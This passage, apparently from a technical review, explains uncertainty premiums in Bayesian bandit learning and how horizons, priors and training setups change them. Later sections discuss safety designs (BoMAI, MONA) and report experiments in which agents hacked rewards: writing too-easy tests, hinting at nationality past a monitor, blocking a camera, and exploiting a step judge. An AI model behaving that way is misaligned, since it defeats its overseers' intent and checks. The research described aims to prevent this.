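For v = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, v/c is 9.5 and the formula gives a premium of 0.58. But trying the option once and then committing is enough to justify a premium of 0.64. The exact premium must be at least that high, and the diffusion premium higher still, so 0.58 is too low.

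This isn't an isolated case. Yao sets the formula beside exact values for 30 combinations of prior variance and discount factor, and in ten of them it is below the exact premium. For a variance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 0.185 instead of 0.353. Yao says that approximations without Chernoff's correction are too high, which is true of the diffusion premium itself but not of this formula for it. The formula can also be too high. For v = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 1.94 standard deviations, when even a learner that sees no noise has a premium of only 1.72. It is safer to check any value from the formula against the ceiling and the floor before using it. (Russo also cites a later approximation by Stephen Chick and Noah Gans, from 2009.)

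### Confidence bounds and one-step lookahead

The premium shrinks as the learner gathers rewards, but at a different rate from the usual exploration bonuses. The table below uses Yao's exact values for a discount factor of 0.99 and a noise variance of 1. The learner starts with no information about the mean, so after n rewards its belief has variance 1/n.

| Rewards seen | Standard deviation of belief | Premium if it must commit after one more trial | Exact premium | Bonus from a 99 per cent confidence bound |
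|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.164 | 0.353 | 0.736 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.329 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.055 | 0.233 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.074 |

The confidence bound in the last column ranks options by the 99 per cent quantile of the learner's belief. Its bonus is always 2.33 standard deviations, so it falls by a factor of ten between 10 and 1,000 rewards, while the exact premium falls by a factor of 56. The bonus is about twice the exact premium after 10 rewards and almost twelve times the exact premium after 1,000.

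The difference arises because the confidence bound measures how good the option might be, whereas the premium also depends on whether the learner can find out in time. Russo warns that confidence-bound algorithms can explore wastefully when the noise is large relative to the horizon. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 100, and ten choices remain. The theoretically suggested quantile, 1 − 1/10, adds a bonus of 1.28. But the learner can see at most nine rewards before its last choice. Even if it could see all nine immediately after the first trial, its premium would be only 0.26. If the safe reward were 0.5 above the uncertain option's mean, the confidence bound would favour the uncertain option, but a Bayes-optimal learner would take the safe one.

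The smaller premium is still large enough for good performance over long horizons. Lattimore measures regret, which is the expected reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the option that is truly best. For a learner that begins with no information and follows the finite-horizon index, he proves that the regret over n steps is at most a constant times the sum, over the inferior options, of

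log(n)/Δ + Δ,

where Δ is the amount by which an option's mean falls short of the best one. UCB has a guarantee of the same form. In simulations with 2, 5 and 10 options and horizons of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the index strategy clearly outperformed both UCB and Thompson sampling. It does take a slightly greater risk of missing the best option altogether. Lattimore estimates that this risk is of the order of log(n)/n, compared with 1/n for UCB.

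One-step lookahead errs in the opposite direction. It values a trial as if the learner had to commit immediately afterwards (third column of the table). It can never overvalue a trial in these problems, because the learner could always choose to commit at that point. But it leaves out the value of results that matter only in combination. After 10 rewards it gives a little under half of the exact premium, and after 1,000 only about a quarter.

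With rewards of 1 or 0, one-step lookahead may assign no value to a trial. An example is the earlier option with 17 successes and 19 failures, compared with a safe reward of 0.5. One more success would raise its posterior mean only to 0.486, so a learner using one-step lookahead would take the safe option. Raising the mean above 0.5 would take three successes in a row. A Bayes-optimal learner tries the option because the exact calculation includes such runs.

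### Settling on the worse option

Because the premium shrinks, a Bayes-optimal learner can give up on an option that is really the better one. Suppose the discount factor is 0.75, the safe option gives 0.6, and the learner has a uniform prior about an option that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The untried option has an index of 0.6211, so the learner tries it. If the first trial fails, the posterior mean drops to 1/3. Even a success on the next trial would raise the index only to 0.5760, which is below 0.6, so the learner switches to the safe option. It also switches after a success followed by a failure. The probability that it switches in one of these two ways is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, and once it switches it never returns.

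When the safe reward is exactly at the break-even value, the learner is indifferent at the start. *Structural Properties* proves that if it tries the uncertain option and the first reward is even slightly below the prior mean, it should take the safe option from then on. For example, suppose ten choices remain, and the prior and noise variances are both 1. The break-even value is then between 0.64 and 0.90 above the prior mean. An uncertain option whose true mean is 1 above the prior mean is better than the safe one, but its first reward still has a 16 per cent chance of falling below the prior mean, and the learner would then never choose it again.

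More patience makes this kind of mistake less likely but can't rule it out. With any fixed discount factor below 1, a long enough run of bad luck will bring the index below the safe reward. The learner knowingly accepts this risk. In the example with ten choices, it is indifferent between the options even though it believes the uncertain one has an 18 to 26 per cent chance of being better. With 10,000 choices and the same variances, it would be indifferent only when that chance was about 0.1 to 1.5 per cent.

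## Whether a shorter horizon removes the premium

Because the premium comes from later choices, a designer who doesn't want a learner to experiment could give it fewer later choices to plan for. A hospital might set up a treatment-recommending program to consider outcomes for only the next patient, or the next two. Suppose the program gives no weight to anything beyond that horizon.

A horizon of one always removes the premium, because the learner has no later choice to improve. With a horizon of two or more, whether a premium remains depends on the prior, and the premium can still be large if the prior is very wide.

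### As a deadline approaches

The premium also falls without any intervention as a fixed deadline approaches, because the break-even value depends on the number of choices left. This happens even if the learner's belief stays the same. Suppose a doctor has an established treatment that works with probability 0.58 and an untried one with a uniform prior. The break-even value is 0.591 with three patients left and 0.556 with two, so the doctor should try the new treatment with three patients left but not with two.

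Lattimore thinks this deadline effect, which UCB and Thompson sampling lack, improves the index strategy's performance in practice.

A learner with a constant discount factor has no deadline effect, because its effective horizon never changes. Its absence may matter less than expected. Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, simulated clinical trials with a fixed number of patients but used the discounted index. They report that in most trials, with a suitable discount factor, this index performed almost identically to one built for a fixed end, and took less computation.

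### A rare jackpot

Shortening the horizon works very well on some options. Suppose an option always pays 1 with probability m, and otherwise always pays 0, so that one trial shows which kind it is. With T choices left and a safe reward of s, trying the option first is worth

Tm + (1 − m)(T − 1)s.

If the option pays, the learner stays with it for all T steps. If it doesn't, the learner takes the safe reward on the other T − 1. Setting this equal to the safe total of Ts gives the break-even value:

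s = Tm / (1 + (T − 1)m).

For m = 0.01, the values are:

| Choices left | Break-even safe reward | Premium over the mean of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

With 100 choices left, the learner would pass up a safe reward of almost 0.50 for a 1 per cent chance of finding a jackpot, but with two choices left, it would pass up no more than 0.02. When Tm is small, the break-even value is close to Tm, so cutting the horizon to a tenth cuts the value to about a tenth.

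As long as the prize can't be larger than 1, a designer worried about a learner chasing unlikely prizes could reasonably take this as a strong argument for short horizons.

### Two choices and a wide prior

A normal belief puts no upper limit on how good an option might be. With a noise variance of 1, the earlier formula for two choices gives a premium of

0.276 × v / √(1 + v),

where v is the prior variance. This rises from 0.195 when v is 1 to 2.75 when v is 100. For large v it is close to 0.276 × √v, so it keeps growing in proportion to the prior width.

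Very wide priors are common in practice. Smith and Villar give each treatment a flat prior over the real line, which keeps earlier data from affecting their comparisons. A flat prior is the limit of a normal prior as its variance grows without bound. A learner with such a prior and two choices left would pick an untried option no matter how good the safe one was.

The table compares the two-choice learner with a patient learner whose discount factor is 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The noise variance is 1 throughout.

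| Prior width | Premium with two choices | Premium at a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.75 | 17.1 to 17.2 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 1.22 to 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.055 |

The patient learner with a prior width of 0.1 has a premium of 0.055 by Yao's exact values, and Bather's bound shows that it can't exceed 0.071. The two-choice learner with a prior width of 10 will give up 50 times as much expected reward on its next step. Even with a prior width of 0.5, the two-choice learner has a slightly larger premium than this patient one. We therefore can't infer much about a learner's premium from its horizon unless we also know its prior.

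### How quickly the premium falls

Within each row of that table, the shorter horizon gives the smaller premium. The next table shows how fast the premium, measured in prior standard deviations, falls as the horizon shrinks. The two middle columns give Yao's exact values, which assume a noise variance of 1, converted to these units. The last column gives the ceiling on the premium for a learner that sees no noise.

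| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Prior width 0.1 | Prior width 0.32 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.73 | 1.36 | 1.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.55 | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Halving the effective horizon from 200 to 100 steps lowers the premium by about 25 per cent for the narrowest prior, but by only 12 per cent for the learner that observes rewards without noise. When the prior is narrow compared with the noise, the learner needs many rewards to shift its estimate much, and a short horizon leaves too few steps to collect them. Bather's bound is roughly proportional to the square root of the effective horizon in this range, so halving the horizon lowers the bound by about 30 per cent.

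A learner that quickly finds out what an option is worth still has most of its horizon left to use that knowledge. The horizon must also change a lot to make much difference to how exceptional an option must be to justify a trial. Halving a horizon of a million steps lowers the noise-free ceiling only from 4.12 to 3.98 standard deviations. To halve the ceiling of a learner with 10,000 steps, the designer would have to cut its horizon to about 57 steps.

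Russo's theorem implies that noise doesn't change this slow decline for extremely patient learners. When their effective horizon H is long enough, their premium is about √(2 log H) prior standard deviations. Slightly shortening a long horizon therefore barely lowers the premium, and most of the fall comes in the last few steps.

### Bounded rewards and long tails

With two choices left, the premium depends on how far one trial can raise the posterior mean. If rewards always lie between 0 and 1, the posterior mean cannot exceed 1, which limits the premium.

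The jackpot option is the worst case because no other option with the same limits and mean has a larger premium. Suppose one trial revealed an option's true mean, which can only make the trial more valuable. For a given posterior mean m, the chance of a large gain is then greatest when the learner's belief is as spread out as possible, with all its probability on 0 and 1, as it is for the jackpot option.

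The jackpot's own premium is largest when m = 1/(1 + √T), where it equals

(√T − 1) / (√T + 1).

This comes to 0.17 with two choices left, 0.52 with ten and 0.82 with a hundred. A learner with two choices left will therefore never give up more than about 17 per cent of the range of possible rewards on its next step. That can still be a large amount if the range is wide. If rewards run from 0 to 1,000, the learner may give up as much as 172.

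There is no such limit if the prior has long tails, meaning that extreme values are unlikely but not negligible. Suppose an option's true mean could be 10 or −10, each with probability 0.05. It could also be 100 or −100, each with probability 0.005, and so on, with each tenfold larger value being ten times rarer. Otherwise it is 0. The posterior mean is then 0. Suppose also that one trial reveals the true value.

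The two-choice premium is 0.95 if the list of possible values stops at 100 and 2.84 if it extends to a million. The added outcomes have a combined probability of about 0.1 per cent, and half of them are losses. Each further power of ten adds about 0.47, because the prize grows as fast as its probability shrinks and the learner can abandon the option after a loss. If the list never stops, the premium has no upper limit, even though the learner is planning for only two choices.

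The designer has to decide where the prior's list of possible outcomes stops, usually without data on the rarest ones. A designer who can't justify a particular limit in the prior could cap the reward instead, for example by counting any reward above 1 as 1.

### Narrowing the prior instead

Designers could also keep the horizon and narrow the prior. In the earlier table, a learner with a prior width of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 has a premium of at least 1.22. Cutting its horizon to two equally weighted choices lowers the premium to 0.195, and cutting its prior width to 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.055.

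Narrowing the prior is the better method if the learner has evidence to support it. That evidence can come from past records or from trials that somebody else runs, and the learner then stops experimenting because it knows the answer.

Narrowing the prior without evidence makes the learner overconfident. With a prior variance of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, the learner behaves as if it had already seen 100 rewards. If its prior mean is 0 and it then sees 20 rewards that average 1, its posterior mean rises only to 0.17, while a learner with a prior variance of 1 would reach 0.95. A short horizon doesn't cause this problem, because a myopic learner with a prior variance of 1 also reaches 0.95 after the same rewards, and would switch to the uncertain option if the safe option's reward were lower than that.

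False confidence also makes a learner slow to leave a bad option. Suppose the prior mean is 0.2, the safe reward is 0, and the option's rewards actually average −1. With a prior variance of 0.01, the posterior mean falls below zero only after about 20 such rewards. With a prior variance of 1, a single reward of −1 brings it below zero.

The prior's mean matters as much as its width. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, set an exercise about a seller who doesn't know which price brings in the most revenue. The best price, 50, brings in an average of 1,839 a week. With a prior mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 400 for every price, untried prices look better than anything the seller could really earn, so disappointing results encourage the seller to try other prices. With a prior mean of 500 and the same standard deviation, the revenue at the best price is more than three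 standard deviations above what the seller expects. A mediocre price can then look so good that the seller sees little reason to try others. Powell and Ryzhov warn that one-step lookahead "can be quite sensitive to the prior".

Lattimore gives a more general reason for caution. If a prior favours one option so strongly that the learner's regret is unusually small when that option is best, the learner's regret must be much larger when another option is best. A designer who narrows the prior around the wrong values unknowingly accepts this larger regret.

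### What a short horizon costs

Planning over a short horizon has no drawback if the problem itself is short. Smith and Villar's example is a rare disease, where the patients in a trial may be a large share of everyone who will ever need the treatment. The learner has little reason to accept worse results for trial patients in order to help later ones, because there are few later patients.

A short horizon can lose a lot of reward when many choices follow. Suppose there are 100 steps, a safe option that gives 0.3 each time, and plenty of jackpot options, each with a 10 per cent chance of always giving 1. A learner that counts only the next two rewards at every step would try a jackpot option only if the safe reward were below 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, so it takes the safe option every time and collects 30. A learner that counts all the remaining steps tries one jackpot option after another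 until one succeeds, which takes ten tries on average, and its expected total is about 91.

Small errors in the horizon reduce the learner's reward much less. Edwards explains that a slightly inaccurate index rarely changes the learner's choice, and that when it does, the two options have similar indices, so the wrong choice loses little reward. A doctor who plans for 90 patients instead of 100 would probably do almost as well, but planning for only two could rule out every new treatment.

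A short horizon can also make a learner more reckless. In the earlier example of irreversible harm, the dangerous action gives a reward of 0.6 and the safe one 0.5, but each use of the dangerous action has a 10 per cent chance of ending all later reward. Suppose the learner counts only the next two rewards at every step. Taking the dangerous action twice has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, while taking the safe action first gives at most 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.10. The learner therefore takes the dangerous action every time, and has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten steps.

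If the learner counts three rewards instead of two, taking the dangerous action first is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.14 = 1.626, but waiting for one step is worth 0.5 + 1.14 = 1.64. The learner therefore waits, and because it always plans three steps ahead, it makes the same choice at every step and never takes the dangerous action.

The learner in this example knows the danger exactly, so it places no uncertainty premium on the dangerous action. Shortening its horizon only removes its reason to protect its future. Likewise, a learner that counts only the next week ignores the harm from a drug that relieves pain today but damages the kidneys after a month. A designer who shortens the horizon to prevent risky experiments may therefore get a learner that leaves promising new treatments untried and readily uses one known to be dangerous.

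### When shortening is enough

Suppose the designer can accept a premium of up to ε. A horizon of one is always short enough. A longer horizon, H, is certainly short enough if

(H − 1) × E[max(θ − μ − ε, 0)] ≤ ε,

where θ is the option's true mean and μ is its posterior mean. This extends the earlier ceiling for normal rewards, which assumes that one trial reveals θ exactly, to any kind of belief. Edwards uses the same assumption for a quick upper bound when he computes the index.

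The table gives the longest horizon that this condition allows when ε is 0.1.

| Belief about the option's true mean | Longest horizon that is certainly short enough |
|---|---|
| Normal, width 0.1 | 13 |
| 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 2 |
| Normal, width 1 | 1 |
| The long-tailed belief with values up to a million | 1 |

The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores noise. For the uniform belief and rewards of 1 or 0, the exact premium is 0.091 with three choices, so three would also be acceptable. For the normal belief with a width of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the premium is only 0.055 at an effective horizon of 100. The table's limits are safe even if the designer doesn't know how noisy the rewards are.

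A small premium isn't enough if the learner can do irreversible or delayed harm. The horizon then has to be long enough to include that harm, or the designer has to prevent it another way, such as by removing the dangerous actions. In the example with the 10 per cent danger, a horizon of two was too short, but three was enough. Three is also short enough to keep the premium below 0.1 for another option about which the learner has a uniform belief. In other cases, no single horizon can both include the harm and keep the premium small, such as when the harm takes 50 steps to appear and the prior on another option has a width of 1.

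It also matters which rewards the learner counts. Powell and Ryzhov distinguish problems where every reward counts from problems where only the final choice does. A learner that makes ten choices but counts only the last reward can use the first nine to experiment without giving up any reward it counts. In the two-choice problem with a uniform prior and rewards of 1 or 0, counting only the second reward raises the break-even value from 0.556 to 0.667, because the learner no longer loses anything by forgoing the safe reward on the first trial. With a normal belief, the learner would try the uncertain option first however good the safe one was. A horizon of one therefore removes the premium only if the one reward the learner counts is the reward of the step it is about to take.

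## Whose horizon counts

The designers of the hospital program in the last section set its single horizon directly. Someone who trains an agent by trial and error usually sets the episode length instead, which is how long the agent interacts with the task before it restarts. Episode length alone doesn't determine how the agent values uncertain options, because what the agent learns in one episode may still be useful in the next, and someone other than the agent may count the later rewards.

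### Episodes, memory and training

An agent's memory horizon is the number of later steps at which it can still use an observation. Its learning horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards affect whether training reinforces an action. Either can be longer or shorter than an episode.

Suppose there are two one-step episodes. In both, the agent chooses between a safe reward of 0.52 and the uncertain option with a uniform prior. The option's success probability is the same in both episodes.

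| Does the agent remember the first episode? | What it maximizes | Break-even safe reward | Expected total with a safe reward of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Each episode's reward separately | 0.500 | 1.04 |
| Yes | Each episode's reward separately | 0.500 | 1.04 |
| No | The sum over both episodes | 0.500 | 1.04 |
| Yes | The sum over both episodes | 0.556 | 1.093 |

The premium appears only in the last row. An agent that maximizes the sum but forgets the first result would get 0.5 + 0.52 = 1.02 by trying the uncertain option first, which is less than the 1.04 from taking the safe option twice, so it takes the safe option both times. An agent that remembers everything but maximizes each episode separately does the same, because it counts only the current episode, where 0.52 is more than 0.5. If the safe reward were 0.48, this agent would try the uncertain option first and then make a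 better second choice, but that later benefit would not affect its first choice.

An agent that maximizes each episode's reward separately ignores the value of information for later episodes, but still values information it can use within the current one. If each episode had three steps, the agent would start the first with the three-choice break-even value of 0.591, however many episodes followed.

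Designers often want agents that learn across episodes. In meta-reinforcement learning, they train an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent maximizing total reward over several attempts may do worse in the early ones to learn more about the task. The agent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) keeps its memory between attempts at a task, and its training counts rewards from later attempts as well as the current one. This kind of training can lead to Bayes-optimal experimentation.

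In that work an "episode" contains several "trials", but in *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) a "trial" contains several "episodes". An agent that maximizes the reward of a single episode may therefore have many attempts at the same task, and value uncertain options above their expected reward in the early ones.

*METTA* (2026) gives an example from maze tasks where rewards are rare. An agent with a long memory learned to search more of the maze in its first episode and then headed more directly for the goal in later ones. Agents with shorter effective memories tended to repeat similar searches.

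Maximizing total reward across episodes doesn't always make exploration worthwhile. *Concurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes tasks where exploring loses more reward than later episodes can recover. In the two-episode example, the agent would stop trying the uncertain option if the first trial carried an extra penalty of more than 0.053. Designers who care only about final performance can leave the early rewards out of the total. According to the tutorial, however, this encourages risk-taking.

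Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested the effects of memory and repetition separately. They trained a language model with three billion parameters to choose among three options that each gave a reward of 1 or 0. They scaled the scores so that random choice gets 0 and perfect knowledge gets 1. The model scored 0.704 when the same three options lasted for an average of 30 episodes, but 0.043 when the average was one episode. When the average was 30 episodes but the model's memory was limited to 32 tokens (the units of text it reads), it scored −0.052.

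### A boxed agent that counts one episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), a theoretical agent that remembers every episode but maximizes only the reward of the current one. They were concerned that a very capable agent that maximizes reward indefinitely would try to gain control over whatever supplies the reward.

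BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back replies and rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door first ends the episode, and any remaining steps give zero reward. The agent therefore can't affect the outside world until all the rewards it counts have been given, so power gained outside couldn't increase them.

In the two-episode example, BoMAI would take the safe option twice. In longer episodes, it plans as if its most probable world model were true, so it has no reason to test that model against others. The model may still include unknown facts worth finding out before the episode ends. On its own, BoMAI might never discover a much better option.

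Cohen and colleagues therefore add a separate exploration scheme, in which a human mentor sometimes chooses all the actions for an episode. Before each episode, the system calculates its expected information gain, IG. This measures how much the episode would change its beliefs about the world and the mentor, on average, if the mentor took over. The mentor then takes over with probability

min(1, η × IG),

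where η is a constant that the designers choose.

Suppose the system is certain that the mentor would try the uncertain option. Under the uniform prior, the expected information gain is ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193, so with η = 1 the mentor takes control 19 per cent of the time. After one trial, the expected gain from another falls to 0.137, and the probability to 14 per cent. These figures don't depend on the safe option's reward. They would be the same if that reward were 0.99, although a sensible mentor would then be less likely to try the uncertain option. An uncertainty premium, by contrast, depends on how much reward the learner can get by using the information.

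The mentor takes over less often as the system learns. When the probability p of a takeover is below 1, the information the system expects to gain from an episode's exploration is at least p × IG, or p²/η. The total can't exceed the uncertainty the system started with, so the squares of these probabilities must have a finite expected sum. This still allows an unlimited number of mentor episodes. If the probability in episode i were 1/i, the squares would have a finite sum, but the expected number of takeovers would grow without limit. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once the agent performs well enough, which gives up any guarantee of further improvement.

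BoMAI provably earns, eventually, at least as much reward per episode as its human mentor would, provided that its prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. This is a strong argument for the design, because the agent can become competent without having its own reason to experiment for the sake of later episodes. The mentor makes every choice in the episodes set aside for exploration.

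The safety argument is weaker than the description of the room suggests. BoMAI might adopt a model in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds at the end, which somebody outside could change after the episode. Cohen and colleagues therefore give a lower prior probability to models that need a lot of memory to predict events within an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory. If so, a large enough penalty makes it likely that the agent will eventually stop using models that give it a reason to influence the outside world. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), acknowledges that the arguments about what happens before then are only informal, and that the agent isn't practical to build.

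### Exploration added by the training algorithm

BoMAI's mentor scheme is one way to make a system explore when the agent itself has no reason to. More common methods include random actions and bonuses for unfamiliar situations. If the training algorithm adds 0.05 to the value of any untried option, an agent that counts only the current step values the uncertain option at 0.55 instead of 0.50 and chooses it over a safe reward of 0.52.

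This bonus isn't an uncertainty premium, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone can use the result. The agent would choose the untried option even in the last episode, or if it had no memory, and lose 0.02 in expected reward each time. Shortening the agent's horizon wouldn't stop this exploration, so a designer who wants to stop it has to remove the bonus.

Exploration during training need not carry over to the finished agent. Rentschler and Roberts collected all their training data by choosing actions at random, but trained the agent to maximize reward alone. The random choices gave the people running the training the varied data they needed. But if designers include a bonus for unfamiliar options in the reward itself, the finished agent may keep seeking them out.

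### An overseer who looks further ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to count only the current step but let an overseer judge how useful each action will be later. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, the agent maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

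In the two-episode example, the first trial improves the expected reward of the second episode from 0.52 to 0.593. An accurate overseer would therefore give it an approval of 0.073. The agent then values the uncertain option at 0.573 and tries it. With an unknown safe reward s, the two options are equally good when

0.5 + 1/2 × (2/3 − s) = s,

which gives s = 5/9, exactly the break-even value for a learner with two choices. The agent acts as if it had the full premium, even though it counts only one step. The overseer's horizon determines the size of this premium, and an overseer who considers the trial too dangerous can remove it by withholding approval.

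Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. They compared their method, MONA, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which also counts later rewards, on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, the model earned less training reward, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests.

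In the second task, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor rarely noticed. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

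The third task was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. It could instead block a camera and push in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for this task. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, there was no hacking, and the agent behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases.

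These experiments are relevant because these hacks, like exploration, involve an early action that brings reward only later, although the experiments didn't measure an uncertainty premium. MONA prevents the agent from learning to take such actions unless the overseer can see why they would help. The main advantage claimed for the method is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize the hack.

This protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues set the approval score for a loan summary by giving the summary to a fixed model and checking how well the model's decision turned out. Hints about nationality reappeared because they improved those decisions. In the two-episode example, an overseer who waited for the second episode's reward and gave it to the agent as approval would recreate training on the sum.

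A good overseer may also be hard to build. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid task with one trained from examples. His best run had no hacking but only 11.9 per cent intended behaviour. He trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the poor performance to too little training. We therefore can't conclude much from this result about how well such an overseer could eventually work.

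MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be excellent. Similarly, an overseer who doesn't realize that a trial would be informative won't approve it. In the grid task, lengthening the agent's horizon made hacking more likely but also tended to improve performance, especially when the overseer's judgments were unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues thought that systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first.

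### Scoring one step at a time

Designers have practical reasons to score individual steps even if they aren't worried about long horizons. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, explains that a single reward at the end of a task gives less information about each step as tasks get longer. But scoring every step shortens the learning horizon only if training also ignores the scores of later steps.

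Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, show how much this matters. Their agent has to guess a hidden answer and can first use tools that give unreliable clues, with a penalty for each use. The exact Bayesian plan can be computed for this task, so they could compare it with what the agent learned.

The agent behaved most like the exact plan when it was rewarded only for its final result. It was also trained with a separate score for each step, based on how much closer a clue brought it to a confident answer. With no credit for later scores, it behaved most like one-step lookahead, which ignores what later clues could add. It still gave something up to get information because the score rewarded information directly.

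Wu and colleagues then varied the discount factor for later scores. When the factor rose past a point between 0.5 and 0.7, the agent's choices switched from mostly matching one-step lookahead to mostly matching the exact plan. They also found the difference between final rewards and one-step scores in a small pretrained language model that read descriptions of the tools. The tasks were simple, and the agent knew how reliable each tool was. The comparison shows which of several known methods the agent's choices most resembled, but it doesn't show how the agent made them.

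An agent can also learn to exploit the scores. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* studied this problem in agents that edit videos.

In this 2026 work, a judge scored each step, and its scores kept rising while the quality of the finished edits fell. Reducing the weight of the judge's scores to zero partway through training largely solved the problem. This isn't a test of MONA, because the training counted later rewards. But an agent trained with MONA could also learn actions that only look good to its overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. An agent rewarded for informative trials might likewise learn to run trials that only look informative.

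### Far-sighted behaviour from short-sighted training

Critics of short-horizon training also argue that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a game that an agent plays against its own past choices. At each step it can cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its current reward by 1/2 but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that counts only its current reward should always defect, which averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

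Simple learners with a discount factor of zero almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner still counted only its current reward, but those that had cooperated earlier were now getting higher rewards, so they were more likely to be copied.

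Selecting agents by their total reward could also produce an uncertainty premium. A designer might train many agents to maximize each episode's reward separately, and a few might happen to try the uncertain option first and use the result to choose in the second episode. Over many two-episode tasks with a safe reward of 0.52, these few average 1.093 per task, while the others get 1.04. A designer who keeps the agents with the highest totals will therefore keep the ones that try the uncertain option first.

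Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection between learners. They tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous action, it tended to be cooperating when it received the better rewards produced by earlier cooperation, and it credited those rewards to its current choice.

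Rentschler and Roberts found something similar when they gave later episodes no weight in training. In the three-option task, their agent kept exploring with little loss of performance. They suggest that its value estimates varied almost randomly when it had little evidence, which made it try different options. This is exploration without a premium, since the agent isn't trading reward for information. They also filled its memory with the results of random actions before each test, so it got some information without exploring. In a grid task that required longer sequences of actions, removing the weight on later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

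A further objection is that a capable model might pursue long-term goals that its training never directly rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's version of this argument and accept that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise provide. (Whether trained agents keep exploring beyond the horizons they trained on is a separate question.)

Defenders of short horizons can reply that removing one incentive is still useful, and that the failures in these experiments have identifiable causes. Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem in their game by regularly moving learners between copies of the environment, so a learner no longer benefited from its own earlier cooperation. In the two-episode example, a designer could select agents using only their first episode on each new task. The explorers would average 0.50 and the others 0.52, so selection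 would favour the agents without a premium.

This kind of fix is harder to apply when earlier actions have lasting effects on the environment. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed users' interests and how often different kinds of users returned. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but its audience also changed faster. Moving recommenders between copies of the simulated service did not work well.

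## What trained agents, language models and people do

Trained networks and people don't work through the calculations above, so only experiments can show whether they value uncertain options above their expected reward. A convincing experiment has to show that a learner gives up expected reward for information, and gives up more when it has more choices left or a wider prior. Most of the evidence falls short of this in some way, and the studies of people come closest.

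### Networks trained on many bandits

Suppose a designer trains a network with memory on many thousands of short bandit problems, drawing each option's success probability from the same distribution. The network's average reward is an estimate of its expected reward under a prior equal to that distribution. Training that raises this average should therefore move the network towards Bayes-optimal choices, although nobody gives it a prior or a formula. *Meta-Learning Bandit Policies by Gradient Ascent* (Kveton, Mladenov and colleagues, 2020) trains simpler bandit rules in a similar way, but without any guarantee of reaching the Bayes optimum.

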